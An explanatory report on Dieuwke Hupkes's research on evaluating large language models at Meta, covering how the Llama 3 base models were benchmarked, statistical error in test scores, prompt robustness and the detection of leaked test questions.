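# Dieuwke Hupkes's work on evaluating large language models at Meta, including Llama 3

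## Hupkes's role at Meta and how the Llama 3 base models were tested

Dieuwke Hupkes, a researcher in natural language processing, joined Meta in December 2020. Much of her work there is on evaluating large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn by predicting text. She led the evaluation of the pre-trained Llama 3 models, which Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download. With co-authors, she has also studied how noisy test scores are, how much leaked questions inflate them, whether they hold when the prompt changes, and how to write tests in many languages.

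According to her homepage, Hupkes started out in physics, then took a master's in logic at the University of Amsterdam and stayed for a doctorate on how neural networks process the hierarchical structure of language, which she defended in June 2020. After a brief postdoc, she joined FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, in Paris. Her earlier work is largely about generalization, or how well models handle input unlike their training data. Her 2020 paper on whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways won a prize in 2025, and in 2023 she and her co-authors published a taxonomy of generalization research in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Her interest in generalization leads fairly directly to benchmarks. In the abstract of a 2023 talk, *The (un?)importance of Generalisation in NLP*, she wrote that training corpora had become so large and uncontrolled that they might contain large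 parts of the datasets researchers test on. Her homepage, whose latest dated entry is from August 2025, lists her as a research scientist at Meta.

The same page lists her contribution to Llama 3 as "pretraining evaluations lead" and refers readers to section 5.1 of *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for details. The paper has hundreds of authors. Meta credited it to the "Llama Team", and bibliographies list it under Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues. Section 5.1 is the work of a team, so no single choice in it should be attributed to Hupkes alone.

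### Benchmarks, base models and prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The best known benchmark in this report is MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions on academic and professional subjects that a team at UC Berkeley put together. One question asks how glucose gets into a muscle cell. The right option is through protein transporters called GLUT4, and one of the wrong options is "via hexokinase".

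Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns only to predict the next piece of text, which produces a pre-trained, or base, model. Post-training then tunes the base model to follow instructions and hold conversations, and often improves its mathematics and programming. The smallest Llama 3 model scored 20.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, as a base model and 51.9% after post-training, though the two tests used different prompts. Section 5.1 covers the base models.

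Because a base model simply continues whatever text it receives, the tester has to write the question so that the natural continuation is the answer. Testers usually do this with a few-shot prompt, which shows the model some solved examples before the test question. After five questions that each end in "Answer:" and a letter, the most likely continuation of a sixth is another letter.

The model can answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, based on how likely that token is to come next. The tester compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer. If A has a probability of 0.30, the other letters have 0.10 each, and an irrelevant word has 0.35, the answer is still A because the tester compares only the four letters.

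Not everyone follows that last convention. In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, noticed that Meta's first LLaMA models had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company behind the leaderboard, ran three versions of the test on the same models and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network.

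| Model | Original Berkeley code | HELM (Stanford) | Harness (EleutherAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The Berkeley code compared the probabilities of the four letters. HELM was stricter because it required the right letter to be the most likely token in the whole vocabulary, so the model in the example would have lost the point because of the irrelevant word. The Harness, a library from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, added up the log probabilities of the tokens in each complete answer, including both letter and text, and compared the totals. The prompts also differed slightly. For instance, the Harness left out the opening line that names the subject.

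LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under the Harness and fell behind Falcon-40B, which it beat comfortably under the other two implementations. The gap between the largest and smallest LLaMA also shrank from 28.5 points to 14.6, while GPT-NeoX-20B, which had been close to the 25% expected from random guessing, rose by about seven. These differences came from the test code, not the models. The Harness's maintainers later changed their code to match the original implementation, which resolved the practical problem, but Hugging Face was less sure which scoring method is fairest in general. It might be the one with the highest average score, since that brings out as much ability as possible, but considering only the four answer letters also limits the model's choices and may inflate the scores of weak models.

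### The procedure for Llama 3

The Llama team tested base models of three sizes, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The results are for Llama 3.1, which the paper calls Llama 3. The team's standard benchmarks fall into eight categories. The table lists one benchmark from each category and the number of solved examples in its prompt, according to Meta's *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*.

| Category | Example | Task | Solved examples |
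|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | CommonSenseQA | Everyday questions with several options | 7 |
| Knowledge | TriviaQA-Wiki | Trivia questions with short answers | 5 |
| Reading comprehension | SQuAD | Questions about a passage | 1 |
| Math, reasoning and problem solving | GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 8 |
| Long context | QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 5 |
| Code | HumanEval | Short programs that must pass tests | 0 |
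| Adversarial | GSM-Plus | Altered, harder versions of GSM8K problems | 8 |
| Aggregate | MMLU | Questions from 57 subjects | 5 |

The knowledge example comes from the model card, the information sheet Meta published with the model, because the paper mentions the category but omits it from its list of benchmarks. Section 5.1 also contains separate checks for rewording, harder variants and leaked questions.

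For MMLU, the team compared answer letters, as in the original Berkeley code. It then averaged the scores across subjects, giving each subject equal weight regardless of its number of questions. The 8B model scores 66.7 with this method and 65.6 when every question has equal weight.

Competitors' models are harder to test fairly than one's own, because a developer knows its own model's quirks and has every reason to find the prompt that suits it, while a competitor's model may score lower because of a stray space. The team therefore reran competitors' models through its own pipeline where it could, and reported either that score or the public one, whichever was higher. It used public scores only if they came from "comparable or more conservative settings", which presumably means settings that make the test no easier. Meta adds that it tried to get the best possible scores out of outside models,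 including by fixing problems with how their answers were parsed.

Meta also published the settings for each benchmark, the data its evaluations generated, and a recipe for closely reproducing selected scores in EleutherAI's Harness, the library at the centre of the 2023 dispute. An outsider who gets a different score can therefore look for the cause in the prompts and outputs, whereas in 2023 Hugging Face had to compare three codebases to explain the differences.

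The paper gives an average score per category for the two smaller models but not for the 405B model. Averages are comparable only if every model has a score on every benchmark in the category, and the team could not get all the scores for the 405B's competitors. Some developers had not released their base models. Others offered access through an interface that does not show the token probabilities needed for the letter comparison. The tables for the 405B have no competitor scores in reading comprehension, and in commonsense reasoning they have competitor scores for only one of the five benchmarks.

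### The 2024 results

These scores are out of date, as Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) shows that the company has since moved to a newer line of models. According to the ACTION Institute's *JobBench rankings provided by Radha Poovendran*, Meta promoted Muse Spark 1.1 by citing its first place on a test of realistic professional tasks. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes the same shift across the field, from few-shot prompts to tests of models that act as agents. The scores below are from July 2024 and are given in percentages, with a dash where the paper has no score.

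| Benchmark | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mixtral 8×22B | Llama 3 405B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 | 79.3 | 77.8 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| GSM8K | 57.2 | 52.5 | 46.4 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| MATH | 20.3 | 13.1 | 24.3 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 53.8 | – |
| HumanEval | 37.2 | 30.5 | 32.3 | 58.5 | 45.1 | 61.0 | 67.0 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | 78.1 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 84.7 | 82.2 | 87.5 |
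| OpenBookQA | 45.0 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 47.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 | – |

The team concluded that the 8B model beat its competitors in virtually every category, that the 70B beat Mixtral 8×22B, and that the 405B was competitive with the other models in its class and well ahead of earlier open ones. The detailed tables support this, but with narrower leads than the summary suggests. Across the 19 benchmarks in the tables for reading, code, commonsense, mathematics and general tasks, the 8B comes first on 12 and the 70B beats Mixtral on 11. Some of those wins are by one or two tenths of a point, which is smaller than the margin of error on most scores.

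Commonsense is the category where Llama 3 8B does not lead. It comes first on one of the five benchmarks, and its simple average across them is 65.2, compared with 65.7 for Mistral 7B and 67.0 for Gemma 7B. Llama 3 70B improved on Llama 2 70B by a large margin on most benchmarks, but by less on the commonsense ones, which the team called "likely saturated", meaning that models probably score too high for the benchmarks to separate them.

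Scores on OpenBookQA and SiQA, a test of social situations, do rise little with model size. From the 8B to the 405B model, a fiftyfold increase, OpenBookQA goes from 45.0 to 49.2 and SiQA from 49.5 to 53.7, while GSM8K rises by more than 30 points. But a model that gets half the questions wrong still has room to improve, so saturation in the ordinary sense is an odd explanation for these two. It fits PiQA, a test of physical common sense, better, since all three Llama models score between 81 and 86 there. For OpenBookQA and SiQA, the questions themselves or the way of scoring them seem likelier causes.

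A benchmark can also fail to distinguish models because they all score near chance. On WorldSense, a reasoning test, the three small models score 45.5, 44.9 and 46.0, and Meta notes that guessing would earn about 46 under its scoring. Gemma 7B's first place in that column is therefore not evidence that it reasons better than the other two.

### What taking the better score can and cannot do

The better-score rule protects competitors from a bad rerun. Under this rule, a rival that tested LLaMA-65B with the old Harness code and got 48.8 would have had to report Meta's higher published figure instead. The rule also slightly favours competitors, because they get the better of two scores while the Llama models get only one. When a Llama model still wins, poor testing of the competing model is an unlikely explanation.

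Reporting the higher of a competitor's two scores helps much less with the largest models, where there was often no second score to compare. It also doesn't make the test settings equal. Gemini Ultra scored 88.9 on GSM8K with eleven solved examples in the prompt, while the 405B scored 89.0 with eight, so the difference of a tenth of a point doesn't show which model is better at arithmetic. Meta also chose the benchmarks and judged which outside settings were comparable. If leaked questions have inflated both of a competitor's scores, the higher score is the more inflated one.

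The rule does not check the Llama scores themselves, and at least two of them need checking. On WinoGrande, the model card, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, gives the 8B model 60.5 where the paper has 75.7, and the 405B model 86.7 where the paper has 82.2. The 405B trails GPT-4 by 5.3 points in the paper, but by 0.8 if the card is right. The settings page describes two procedures for WinoGrande, which may explain the differences. One fills the blank with each candidate and compares the probability of the rest of the sentence, and the other compares answer letters, as in MMLU. On SQuAD, the card gives the 405B 89.3, while the paper gives it 81.8, the same as its figure for the 70B. This looks like a copying error, though Meta's documents do not show whether it is one.

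## How much of a difference between two scores is chance

Llama 3 405B solved 61.0% of HumanEval, the test of short programs, and GPT-4 solved 67.0%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap amounts to about ten of them, and another set of 164 could have produced a different winner. To show this kind of uncertainty, the Llama team put a 95% confidence interval around each score in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that is a simple average:

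S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/N)

S is the observed score as a fraction, and N is the number of questions. S(1 − S) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Dividing by N gives the variance of the average, and taking the square root gives the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the true one. In a bell curve, 95% of cases lie within 1.96 standard errors of the middle.

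The interval is widest at a score of 50%, where it is about ±7.7 points on HumanEval and ±0.8 on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Quadrupling the number of questions halves the interval. The margin on the difference between two models' scores is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. For Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 on HumanEval, it is about ±10.4, so chance could easily account for GPT-4's lead of six points. Llama 3 8B's lead of 4.7 points over Mistral 7B on GSM8K is less likely to be due to chance, because with 1,319 questions the margin is ±3.8.

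The approach comes from *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), by Madaan, Singh and colleagues, with Hupkes as last author. The Llama team describes the intervals as a lower bound on the true variation, because the formula covers only the choice of questions. Retraining the model from different starting weights would also change the score, and rewording the prompt might too. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve, which the team admits is wrong, since a score cannot be below 0 or above 100. The team kept the formula because bootstrapping, which estimates the spread by repeatedly redrawing questions from the benchmark at random, gave similar intervals in preliminary checks.

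### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that each question is drawn independently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, points out that reading tests break this assumption because they have several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage tends to get all of them wrong. DROP, a test that Meta also used, has 9,622 questions on only 588 passages. When Miller, who works at Anthropic, allowed for the shared passages in the results of Anthropic's models, the standard error on DROP tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Miller concludes that Llama 3's intervals for reading comprehension are probably too narrow. Intervals for tests that give partial credit are probably too wide, because the formula treats every answer as fully right or fully wrong, and partial scores vary less.

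The error can be larger still when questions are variants of one another. GSM-Symbolic turns grade-school word problems into templates with changeable details. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from it and tested a small mathematics model on them. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. The ordinary confidence interval was about ±7 points in both cases, and with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

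The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of questions per source and ρ measures how strongly results on questions from the same source are correlated. In Qiu's data ρ was about 0.74, so ten variants per template make the standard error 2.8 times as large. But a test with few sources contains too little information to estimate ρ, so the tester has to estimate it from other data.

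Pairing, by contrast, can make a comparison more precise. If two models answer the same questions, both will tend to succeed on the easy ones and fail on the hard ones, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller therefore recommends computing the standard error from the differences on each question:

SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B))

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results. With r = 0.5, a value Miller uses in examples, the HumanEval margin for the 405B and GPT-4 shrinks from ±10.4 to ±7.3, which is still larger than the six-point gap. But a paired comparison requires each model's result on every question, which Meta often lacked for the 405B's competitors. Miller also estimates that a test needs about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time, and suggests at least 1,000 for new benchmarks.

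The formula also fails on very small tests. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives 100% ± 0, which implies no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true scores. The 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that stays between 0 and 100, or a Bayesian interval. Both put the lower limit for 20 out of 20 at about 84%. For most of Llama 3's benchmarks, this problem matters less than shared passages, because a drop from 95% to 92.5% is small compared with a standard error that is three times too small.

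### Ten models that differ only in their seed

Training itself also involves chance, which none of these corrections covers. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models of 7 billion parameters on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. Each run took about 60 hours on 256 graphics processors. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, at 21 points in training. They tested these checkpoints, 41 other models of their own and 32 public models on 13 benchmarks, for a total of more than 280 models and checkpoints.

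They report two main quantities. Seed variance is the standard deviation of the ten models' scores at the same point in training, averaged over the 21 checkpoints. Monotonicity is a rank correlation that measures how steadily a score rises during a run. It equals the share of checkpoint pairs in which the later one scores higher, minus the share in which it scores lower. A value of 1 means the score never fell, and 0 means later checkpoints scored lower than earlier ones as often as they scored higher.

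| Benchmark | Questions | Score from guessing | Mean final score | Seed variance | 95% interval | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | 0 | 11.9 | 1.11 | ±3.98 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 25 | 70.1 | 0.21 | ±0.93 | 0.99 |
| MMLU, standard | 14,042 | 25 | 25.9 | 0.57 | ±0.72 | 0.09 |
| MMLU, cloze | 14,042 | 25 | 37.5 | 0.22 | ±0.79 | 0.95 |

HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Suppose a developer trains one model on each of two data mixtures to find out which is better. By these figures, two runs on the same mixture could easily differ by up to 3.1 points on HumanEval, but only by 0.6 on HellaSwag. A two-point difference between the developer's models could therefore be chance on HumanEval, but probably not on HellaSwag.

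Madaan and colleagues observe that seed variance is generally well below the confidence interval, and that it is closer to what a developer needs for choosing between data mixtures. But their comparison makes seed variance look too small, because it compares one standard deviation with an interval of 1.96 standard errors. When both are scaled by 1.96, the seed effect is larger than the interval on five benchmarks: BIG-Bench Hard, MATH, standard MMLU, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. On those, an interval that doesn't include seed variance leaves out at least half of the uncertainty.

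These figures come from one architecture at one size, and other kinds of training can give different results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), found that the variation between runs was about twice the usual sampling error. In that study, the seed also changed the order of the data.

Cost still keeps most developers from repeating runs. The pretraining experiments in *SPICE* (2026) use a single seed for each configuration. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text with five seeds each, but only for its smallest models, which have 400 million parameters. The result at that size was very clear, because the worst run with one method beat the best run with the other. For the larger models, the reader has to assume that the seed matters no more than it does for the smallest ones.

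### MMLU with and without the letters

The standard MMLU row in the table shows that after 210 billion tokens, the models still average less than a point above random guessing. The monotonicity of 0.09 means that a later checkpoint beat an earlier one only about 55% of the time.

In the standard format, which Meta used for Llama 3, the prompt contains all four options, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer letters. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities of the answer texts. On the same questions, the same ten models averaged 37.5% in the cloze format, with a monotonicity of 0.95. They had evidently learned some of the facts, but not how to match an answer to a letter.

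Larger models with more training show the opposite pattern. The April 2024 version of Llama 3 70B scored 78.7% in the standard format and 60.6% in cloze. A strong model probably loses points in cloze because it cannot compare the options, and a question that asks "which of the following" makes little sense without them. To see when the change happens, the team trained a 13B model from scratch. Its standard score jumped at around 800 billion tokens and stayed above its cloze score from then on.

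The resulting advice is to use the cloze format in early training experiments, where developers train small models on different data or settings and carry the best choice over to a large one. In the standard format, the small models would be guessing, so their scores wouldn't help developers choose. The advice works only if cloze scores also predict how models will later do on the standard test. Madaan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two formats across 70 models. This is encouraging, but those models range from 0.5 to 236 billion parameters, and almost any two tests of knowledge would agree on differences that large. The correlation doesn't establish whether a small early lead between two similar models will last, which is what developers need to know.

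The same paper recommends continuous metrics. A discrete metric counts an answer as right or wrong, so a model gets no credit for becoming more confident in the right answer until that answer becomes the most likely one. A continuous metric uses the probabilities the model assigns. Switching to a continuous metric raised monotonicity from 0.79 to 0.98 on HumanEval, but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K and from 0.37 to 0.29 on AGIEval, a set of questions from human exams.

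### Two signal-to-noise ratios

Madaan and colleagues also use a signal-to-noise ratio to support continuous metrics. The ratio is the mean score of the ten finished models divided by the standard deviation of those scores. HellaSwag gets 608 and HumanEval 7, which seems reasonable. But standard MMLU, on which the models are guessing, gets 52, from a mean of 25.86 and a standard deviation of 0.49. That is higher than the 46 for ARC-Challenge, a science test on which the models score 39.7% against a chance level of 25%.

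The ratio counts the whole score as signal, including the part that a model gets by guessing. Without the 25 points for guessing, MMLU's ratio would drop to about 2 and ARC-Challenge's to 17. Even then, the ratio would measure how repeatable a score is, not how well a test separates models, because it comes from ten copies of one model that ought to score the same. This also weakens the case for continuous metrics, for which the monotonicity results are better evidence. With a continuous metric, MMLU's ratio rises to 348, but the average probability behind it is 0.2511, barely more than an even split between four options.

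*Signal and Noise* (2025), by Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, uses a definition that avoids this problem. Hupkes was not part of the team. Signal is the largest score gap between any two models trained with similar compute, divided by the mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints, also divided by the mean. If every model is guessing, the gaps between them are small, and so is the signal-to-noise ratio. Measuring noise this way also takes little compute, because it needs no repeated training. In a check with twenty 1B models, it correlated well with the variation from different starting weights and different data orders.

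They then tested whether the ratio predicts how reliably a benchmark can rank datasets using small models. Using models trained on 25 datasets, they measured how often the ranking of two small models, of 60 to 750 million parameters, matched the ranking of the 1B models trained on the same data. The rankings matched more often on benchmarks with a higher ratio (a correlation of 0.79), while signal alone and noise alone predicted little. HellaSwag, which has the highest ratio in the 2024 paper, is their example of a test with low noise but also low signal, since models trained on different data score too close together. Their definition of the ratio is better for choosing between datasets, although they tested it against models no larger than about 1B parameters.

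### Item response theory

Another way to reduce noise is to choose the questions better. Item response theory, which comes from human testing, gives each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and gives each test-taker an ability θ. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, it is 73% for a question with a discrimination of 1 and 95% for a question with a discrimination of 3, so the second question is better for telling whether a model's ability is above or below that difficulty. Researchers estimate each question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) from the results of many earlier models.

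In a section titled "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs", Madaan and colleagues tested tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method that uses item response theory to replace a benchmark with 100 representative questions. It estimated average scores fairly well but made comparisons much noisier. Seed variance on HellaSwag rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points. Among the 14 strongest models, a refined version of the method reversed 31% of the pairwise rankings on that benchmark.

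But they compare 100 selected questions with the full benchmark, and any cut of that size adds noise. If the seed affected each question independently, going from 10,042 questions to 100 would multiply seed variance by about ten, from 0.21 to 2.1, which is almost exactly the increase they found. They also needed to compare the selected questions with 100 random ones, but did not.

In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) present a method that picks questions one at a time, as some computerised exams do. After each answer, it updates the estimate of the model's ability and chooses the most informative question for a model at that level, usually one the model has an even chance of getting right. They tested six models on six benchmarks throughout training and measured how much the scores fluctuated between checkpoints, relative to the overall change.

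| Method, with 100 questions | Variation between checkpoints |
|---|---|
| tinyBenchmarks | 30.5 |
| Random questions, ordinary accuracy | 19.8 |
| Random questions, scored with item response theory | 17.8 |
| Questions chosen for each model | 6.1 |

So Madaan and colleagues were right about tinyBenchmarks, which does worse here than a random selection, but the problem lies in giving every model the same questions. This is probably because, as they found in a separate analysis, questions that separate weak models often fail to separate strong ones, which get them all right. Choosing questions for each model addresses this and accounts for most of the improvement in the table. The method needs results from many earlier models (Hofmann and colleagues used 102). It also needs regular updates, because it cannot be used to rank the difficulty of questions that none of those models solved.

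### The advice on early experiments in 2026

The test format can still matter a lot. In a University of Oslo study, *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) ranked six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. They used two reasonable setups. One used cloze questions and accuracy, the other used lettered options and answer probabilities, and the two also combined scores differently. The order of the models changed in 12 of the 15 pairs, and the dataset that came first under one setup came last under the other.

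The Oslo team tested 26 models of 2 billion parameters in four languages to find out which choices are more reliable. They judged each setup by how steadily scores rose during training, how far the scores were from chance, and how stable the ranking of models was. They left out signal-to-noise ratios because researchers define and estimate these in ways that were not comparable with the team's setting. They then repeated the analysis on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often each option beat its alternatives when the rest of the setup stayed the same.

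| Option | 2B models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze format | 76% | 61% |
| Lettered options | 20% | 38% |
| Probability of the right answer | 93% | 63% |
| Accuracy | 6% | 37% |

Both recommendations from 2024 hold up well for small models. For larger models, the recommended choices still do better, but by much less, as one would expect if models must first learn to use the letters. With the larger models, lettered options rose from 33% to 71% on one criterion, the stability of rankings. A third format, which lists the options without letters, did best for the larger models in Norwegian. Qian and colleagues call the effect of scale suggestive, because they had just three larger models and could compare formats only on the Finnish and Norwegian tests. They advise developers to recheck their choice of format and metric as their models grow.

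## Whether a high score survives rewording, harder variants and leaked questions

A score can have a narrow confidence interval and still depend on details unrelated to the ability being tested. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the team varied four such details of MMLU and checked whether the base models' scores changed.

| Detail | What the team tried | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Letters in the solved examples | Different mixes of correct letters across four examples | The answer to all four is A |
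| Answer symbols | Letters in two styles, numbers, common symbols, rare characters | $, &, # and @ replace A, B, C and D |
| Answer order | The same rearrangement for every question | The options at C and D swap places |
| Prompt wording | Five prompts that give the model more or less information | One only asks for an answer, while others call the model an expert |

After four examples with the answer A, a base model may favour A. Changing the order of the options also detects some memorisation, because a model that has learned only the letter of the right answer loses points when the options move. It does not detect a model that has learned the answer's text. The team found its models very robust to all four changes, especially the 405B, but published the results only as charts.

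### Which parts of a prompt matter

In *Mind the instructions*, Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) measured how much each part of a prompt matters, and the Llama team cites their work for its test of example letters. The three researchers used the first LLaMA models and Alpaca, a version tuned to follow instructions, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The models answered 600 questions from ANLI, which asks whether one text supports another, contradicts it or does neither.

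Weber and her co-authors' design can be described simply: ten features of the set-up, including model size, the wording of the instruction, the number of solved examples and the mix of answers among them, in 1,536 combinations. Combinations matter because a feature may help with one instruction and hurt with another. For each feature, they fitted

accuracy = β₀ + β₁λ

where λ marks whether the feature is present, so β₁ is the average change in accuracy that it brings across all the other settings.

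The wording of the instruction had by far the largest effect. Depending on the set-up, large models scored from below chance to 67%. The mix of answers in the examples mattered much less, although repeating a single answer somewhat reduced the larger models' accuracy.

The instruction effect is as large as it is partly because Weber and colleagues picked the two best and two worst of 15 instructions after a trial run. But even when two instructions gave similar accuracy, a model often answered the same question differently under each. The Llama team's charts show a stable average, which can therefore hide many changed answers.

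Llama 3 was stable under five prompts probably both because the models had improved since 2023 and because the test was milder. Weber and colleagues found that larger models are more consistent, which fits the 405B's result. But some of their instructions also changed the words the model had to answer with, while the MMLU prompts always asked for one of four symbols.

### Rewording the questions

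None of the four MMLU changes alters the wording of the question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues reworded the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and OpenBookQA. They had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question, left the answer options unchanged, and tested 34 models, most of them post-trained. On average, a model's answer varied across the six wordings for 15–30% of questions. On MMLU, 28 models did worse on the reworded questions than on the originals, and only one did better.

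The rankings changed much less. Kendall's τ (the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap) was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so at least about 95% of pairs kept their order. As with the correlation between MMLU's two formats, this is weaker evidence about the order of two models a point apart, because MMLU scores in this group range from near chance to 81%.

The lower scores could mean that the models had seen the original wording in training. Lunardi and colleagues suspect this because more models lost points on the older benchmarks, but with only six benchmarks the correlation is not significant. The paraphrases might also be slightly worse questions. To check, they compared the first and last paraphrase of each question and found the same average accuracy, but that would also happen if all five paraphrases were equally flawed.

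### Harder variants

The Llama team also compared ordinary benchmarks with versions designed to trip models up. It used PAWS for paraphrase detection, GSM-Plus for mathematics, and Adversarial SQuAD and Dynabench SQuAD for question answering. PAWS pairs sentences that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, such as "flights from Paris to Rome" and "flights from Rome to Paris". Adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the passage, and Dynabench SQuAD uses questions that people wrote to defeat a model.

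On paraphrase detection, the models did about as well on the hard version as on the ordinary one. In mathematics and question answering, they did substantially worse on the hard versions than on the ordinary ones. The pattern was similar before and after post-training.

The team notes that a drop like this can point to overfitting, where a model has adapted more to the familiar benchmark than to the skill it tests. But harder questions lower every model's score, overfitted or not. Weber and colleagues had separated the two explanations by keeping the hard test fixed and changing only the examples a model learns from. RoBERTa, an older model that needs separate training for each task, did much worse on the hard test after learning from ordinary examples than after learning from hard ones, so it had picked up shortcuts. Prompted LLaMA models did about equally well with either kind of example.

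This fits the good result on PAWS but covers only shortcuts that a model picks up from a few examples in a prompt. The model's pre-training data could also have included GSM8K's questions, and a developer has to search that data to find out.

### How the Llama team looked for leaked questions

In the abstract of her 2023 Bristol talk, Hupkes presents this problem as the latest in a series. Researchers used to test a model on a random part of the data held back from training, but then realised that such scores may not show how well a model generalises. Now that training corpora are uncontrolled, they can no longer be sure that the test data was held back at all.

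In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) show how much leaked questions can inflate a score. They trained a small model with 69 million parameters directly on MMLU's test questions. It scored 89.7% on MMLU, above every model on Stanford's HELM leaderboard at the time, but under 3% on the nine other tests.

Llama 3's training data came to about 15 trillion tokens. The team removed duplicate documents and, by its own account, kept the training sets of common benchmarks out of the high-quality data it used at the end of pre-training. Neither step removes a test question that someone has copied onto a web page. So the team estimated the effect of such copies afterwards, in five steps:

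1. Search the training data for every run of eight consecutive tokens (an 8-gram) in a test question.
2. Calculate the share of the question's tokens that lie inside a run found at least once.
3. Call the question contaminated if that share reaches a threshold.
4. Subtract the model's score on the remaining, "clean" questions from its score on the whole benchmark. The result is the estimated performance gain.
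5. Try different thresholds, and for each benchmark keep the one with the largest statistically significant gain across the three model sizes.

If 12 tokens of a 40-token question appear together on a web page, the overlap is 30%, so the question counts as contaminated at a threshold of 20% but clean at 40%.

The gain depends on how many questions are contaminated as well as on how much better the model does on them. With a contaminated share c,

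whole score = c × contaminated score + (1 − c) × clean score

Subtracting the clean score from both sides gives

gain = c × (contaminated score − clean score)

For HellaSwag, the 405B's gain is 14.3 points and c is 0.85, so the model scores about 16.8 points (14.3 / 0.85) higher on the contaminated questions than on the clean ones. The last column of the table applies the same calculation to other benchmarks.

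| Benchmark | Contaminated | Gain, 8B | Gain, 70B | Gain, 405B | Contaminated minus clean, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| AGIEval | 98% | 8.5 | 19.9 | 16.3 | 16.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 | 16.8 |
| PiQA | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 14.7 |
| WorldSense | 73% | −3.1 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 |
| GSM8K | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Natural Questions | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

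Overlap with the training data does not always inflate a score. In Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, half the questions count as contaminated, but the models do hardly any better on those.

The method gave no usable estimate for MMLU (the best known knowledge test), MMLU-Pro, or the two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Even at high thresholds, it marked so many questions as contaminated that the team could not make a sound comparison.

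### The study behind the method

*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024), on which Hupkes is last author, introduced the method. Earlier developers had each picked their own definition of a contaminated question, and most had concluded that contamination hardly mattered. Singh and colleagues proposed judging a definition by whether a model does better on the questions it flags, as it should if those questions give it an unfair advantage.

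They compared four definitions on 13 benchmarks and seven models, of which four were the original LLaMA models and three were Pythia models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. The two most relevant definitions here are token-match, which is essentially the one the Llama team used, and longest-match, which is new in this study. Token-match counts all tokens inside any matching run, while longest-match counts only the tokens in the single longest match. The difference matters because a question can have many short matches with unrelated pages. A phrase such as "to make every square inch of the" can appear anywhere, and seeing it does not help a model solve the problem.

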